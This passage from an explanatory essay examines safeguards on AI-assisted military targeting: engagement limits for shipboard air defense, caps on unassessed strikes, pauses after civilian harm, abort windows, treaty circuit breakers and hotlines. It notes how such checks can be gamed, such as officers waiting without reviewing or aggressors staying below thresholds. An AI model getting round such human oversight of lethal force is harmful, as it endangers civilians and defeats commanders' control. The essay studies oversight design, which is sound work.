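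The limits suit the ship because they rule out most mistakes. Airliners don't fly five meters above the sea, and anything heading for the ship at 900 meters a second is almost certainly a weapon. The object's behavior also settles whether the crew may shoot it down. In a city, the same limits don't answer the difficult questions. A truck's shape and location don't reveal whether it is carrying missiles or furniture, or who is standing behind it.

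Only the limit on the number of strikes works about equally well in both places, because it caps the harm however wrong the software is. But a cap of 20 still allows 20 wrong strikes. That may be tolerable if the mistakes waste interceptors on decoys, but much less so if they hit trucks with families inside.

Limits can fail at sea too. Friendly jets may fly through the protected area, and a rule that covers only very fast or very low objects would miss a slow drone at medium height. Someone has to keep checking that the commander's assumptions still hold, and switch the system off if they don't.

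Armed forces may also extend automatic firing from air defense to situations where it doesn't belong. At least 89 militaries use air defense systems, and Bode and Watts argue that decades of operating them have made a small human role seem normal. The argument for letting a ship's guns fire by themselves depends on an empty sky and an incoming missile, so it doesn't support automatic attacks on trucks in a city.

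### Brakes on the pace

For strikes that can wait, a command could limit its pace to what its staff can review, most simply by capping the number of strikes whose results nobody has assessed. If the cap were 100 and the faulty building code were behind 2 percent of targets, about two wrong strikes would be unassessed at any time, however fast the software worked. If assessments took six hours, the force could make about 17 strikes an hour. Cutting the delay to one hour would allow 100, so commanders who wanted to go faster would have a reason to invest in damage assessment.

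The cap works only if analysts assess whether the target was correctly identified as well as whether it was hit. An analyst who checks only whether the bomb hit the "barracks" may record a success without noticing that the building was a clinic. A command might also need exceptions for troops under attack, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to apply them too broadly.

Another safeguard is an automatic pause after suspected civilian harm. The Foreign Policy In Focus article on Maven proposes that Congress require the military to temporarily stop using the system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent review and a public explanation would follow. The article compares this to the "error budget" that some software companies use. When a service fails more often than its budget allows, engineers stop releasing new features until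 they have fixed the problem.

After Minab, this could have meant suspending Maven for planned strikes on buildings in the first days of the war. Many officers would consider that unacceptable, and an enemy who knew of the rule could invent civilian deaths to trigger it. A narrower pause would delay fewer strikes. If a tenth of the targets relied on records more than five years old, the command could delay strikes on those and continue with the rest. If old records caused the error at the school, this would have stopped it from recurring.

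Abort windows work on a much shorter timescale. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when necessary. The figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers understand very little of the situation in under three seconds and gain little more understanding after about seven.

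A driver can look up to check the road, but an officer reading a target file can't check the target that way. Five seconds might be enough to stop a strike the officer already doubts, but it is far too short to investigate one. ARI says the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the figure at about a minute, and even that did not prevent the shootdown. The rule would do little harm to planned strikes and might prevent some accidental ones, but an officer could comply by waiting without checking anything.

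None of these brakes stops the other side. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests a treaty that would require every country to build a circuit breaker into its military AI. If the number of troops, fronts or types of weapon grew too quickly, the software would pause or scale back attacks on all sides while leaving the sensors running. The center accepts that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold and that defenders could suffer short-term defeats.

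Verification looks like an even bigger obstacle. The center cites chemical weapons inspections as a precedent, but those inspectors can count shells and seal a factory, whereas a country could remove a circuit breaker from its software an hour after inspectors left. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't done so.

Direct communication requires less trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and US and Russian officers used a telephone line to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that communication reduced conflict by 22.5 points in one set of simulated conflicts between language models. The models aren't governments, but the result is consistent with the purpose of hotlines, which is to let a side explain a mistake before the other responds.

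But a phone call takes minutes, and the leaders can't make one until they know that something has gone wrong. If Blue and Red respond to each other every 30 seconds, they may have exchanged ten moves before anyone picks up. A hotline would be more useful if both forces also required a person to approve any step that the other side could mistake for the start of an attack, and gave that person time to call first.
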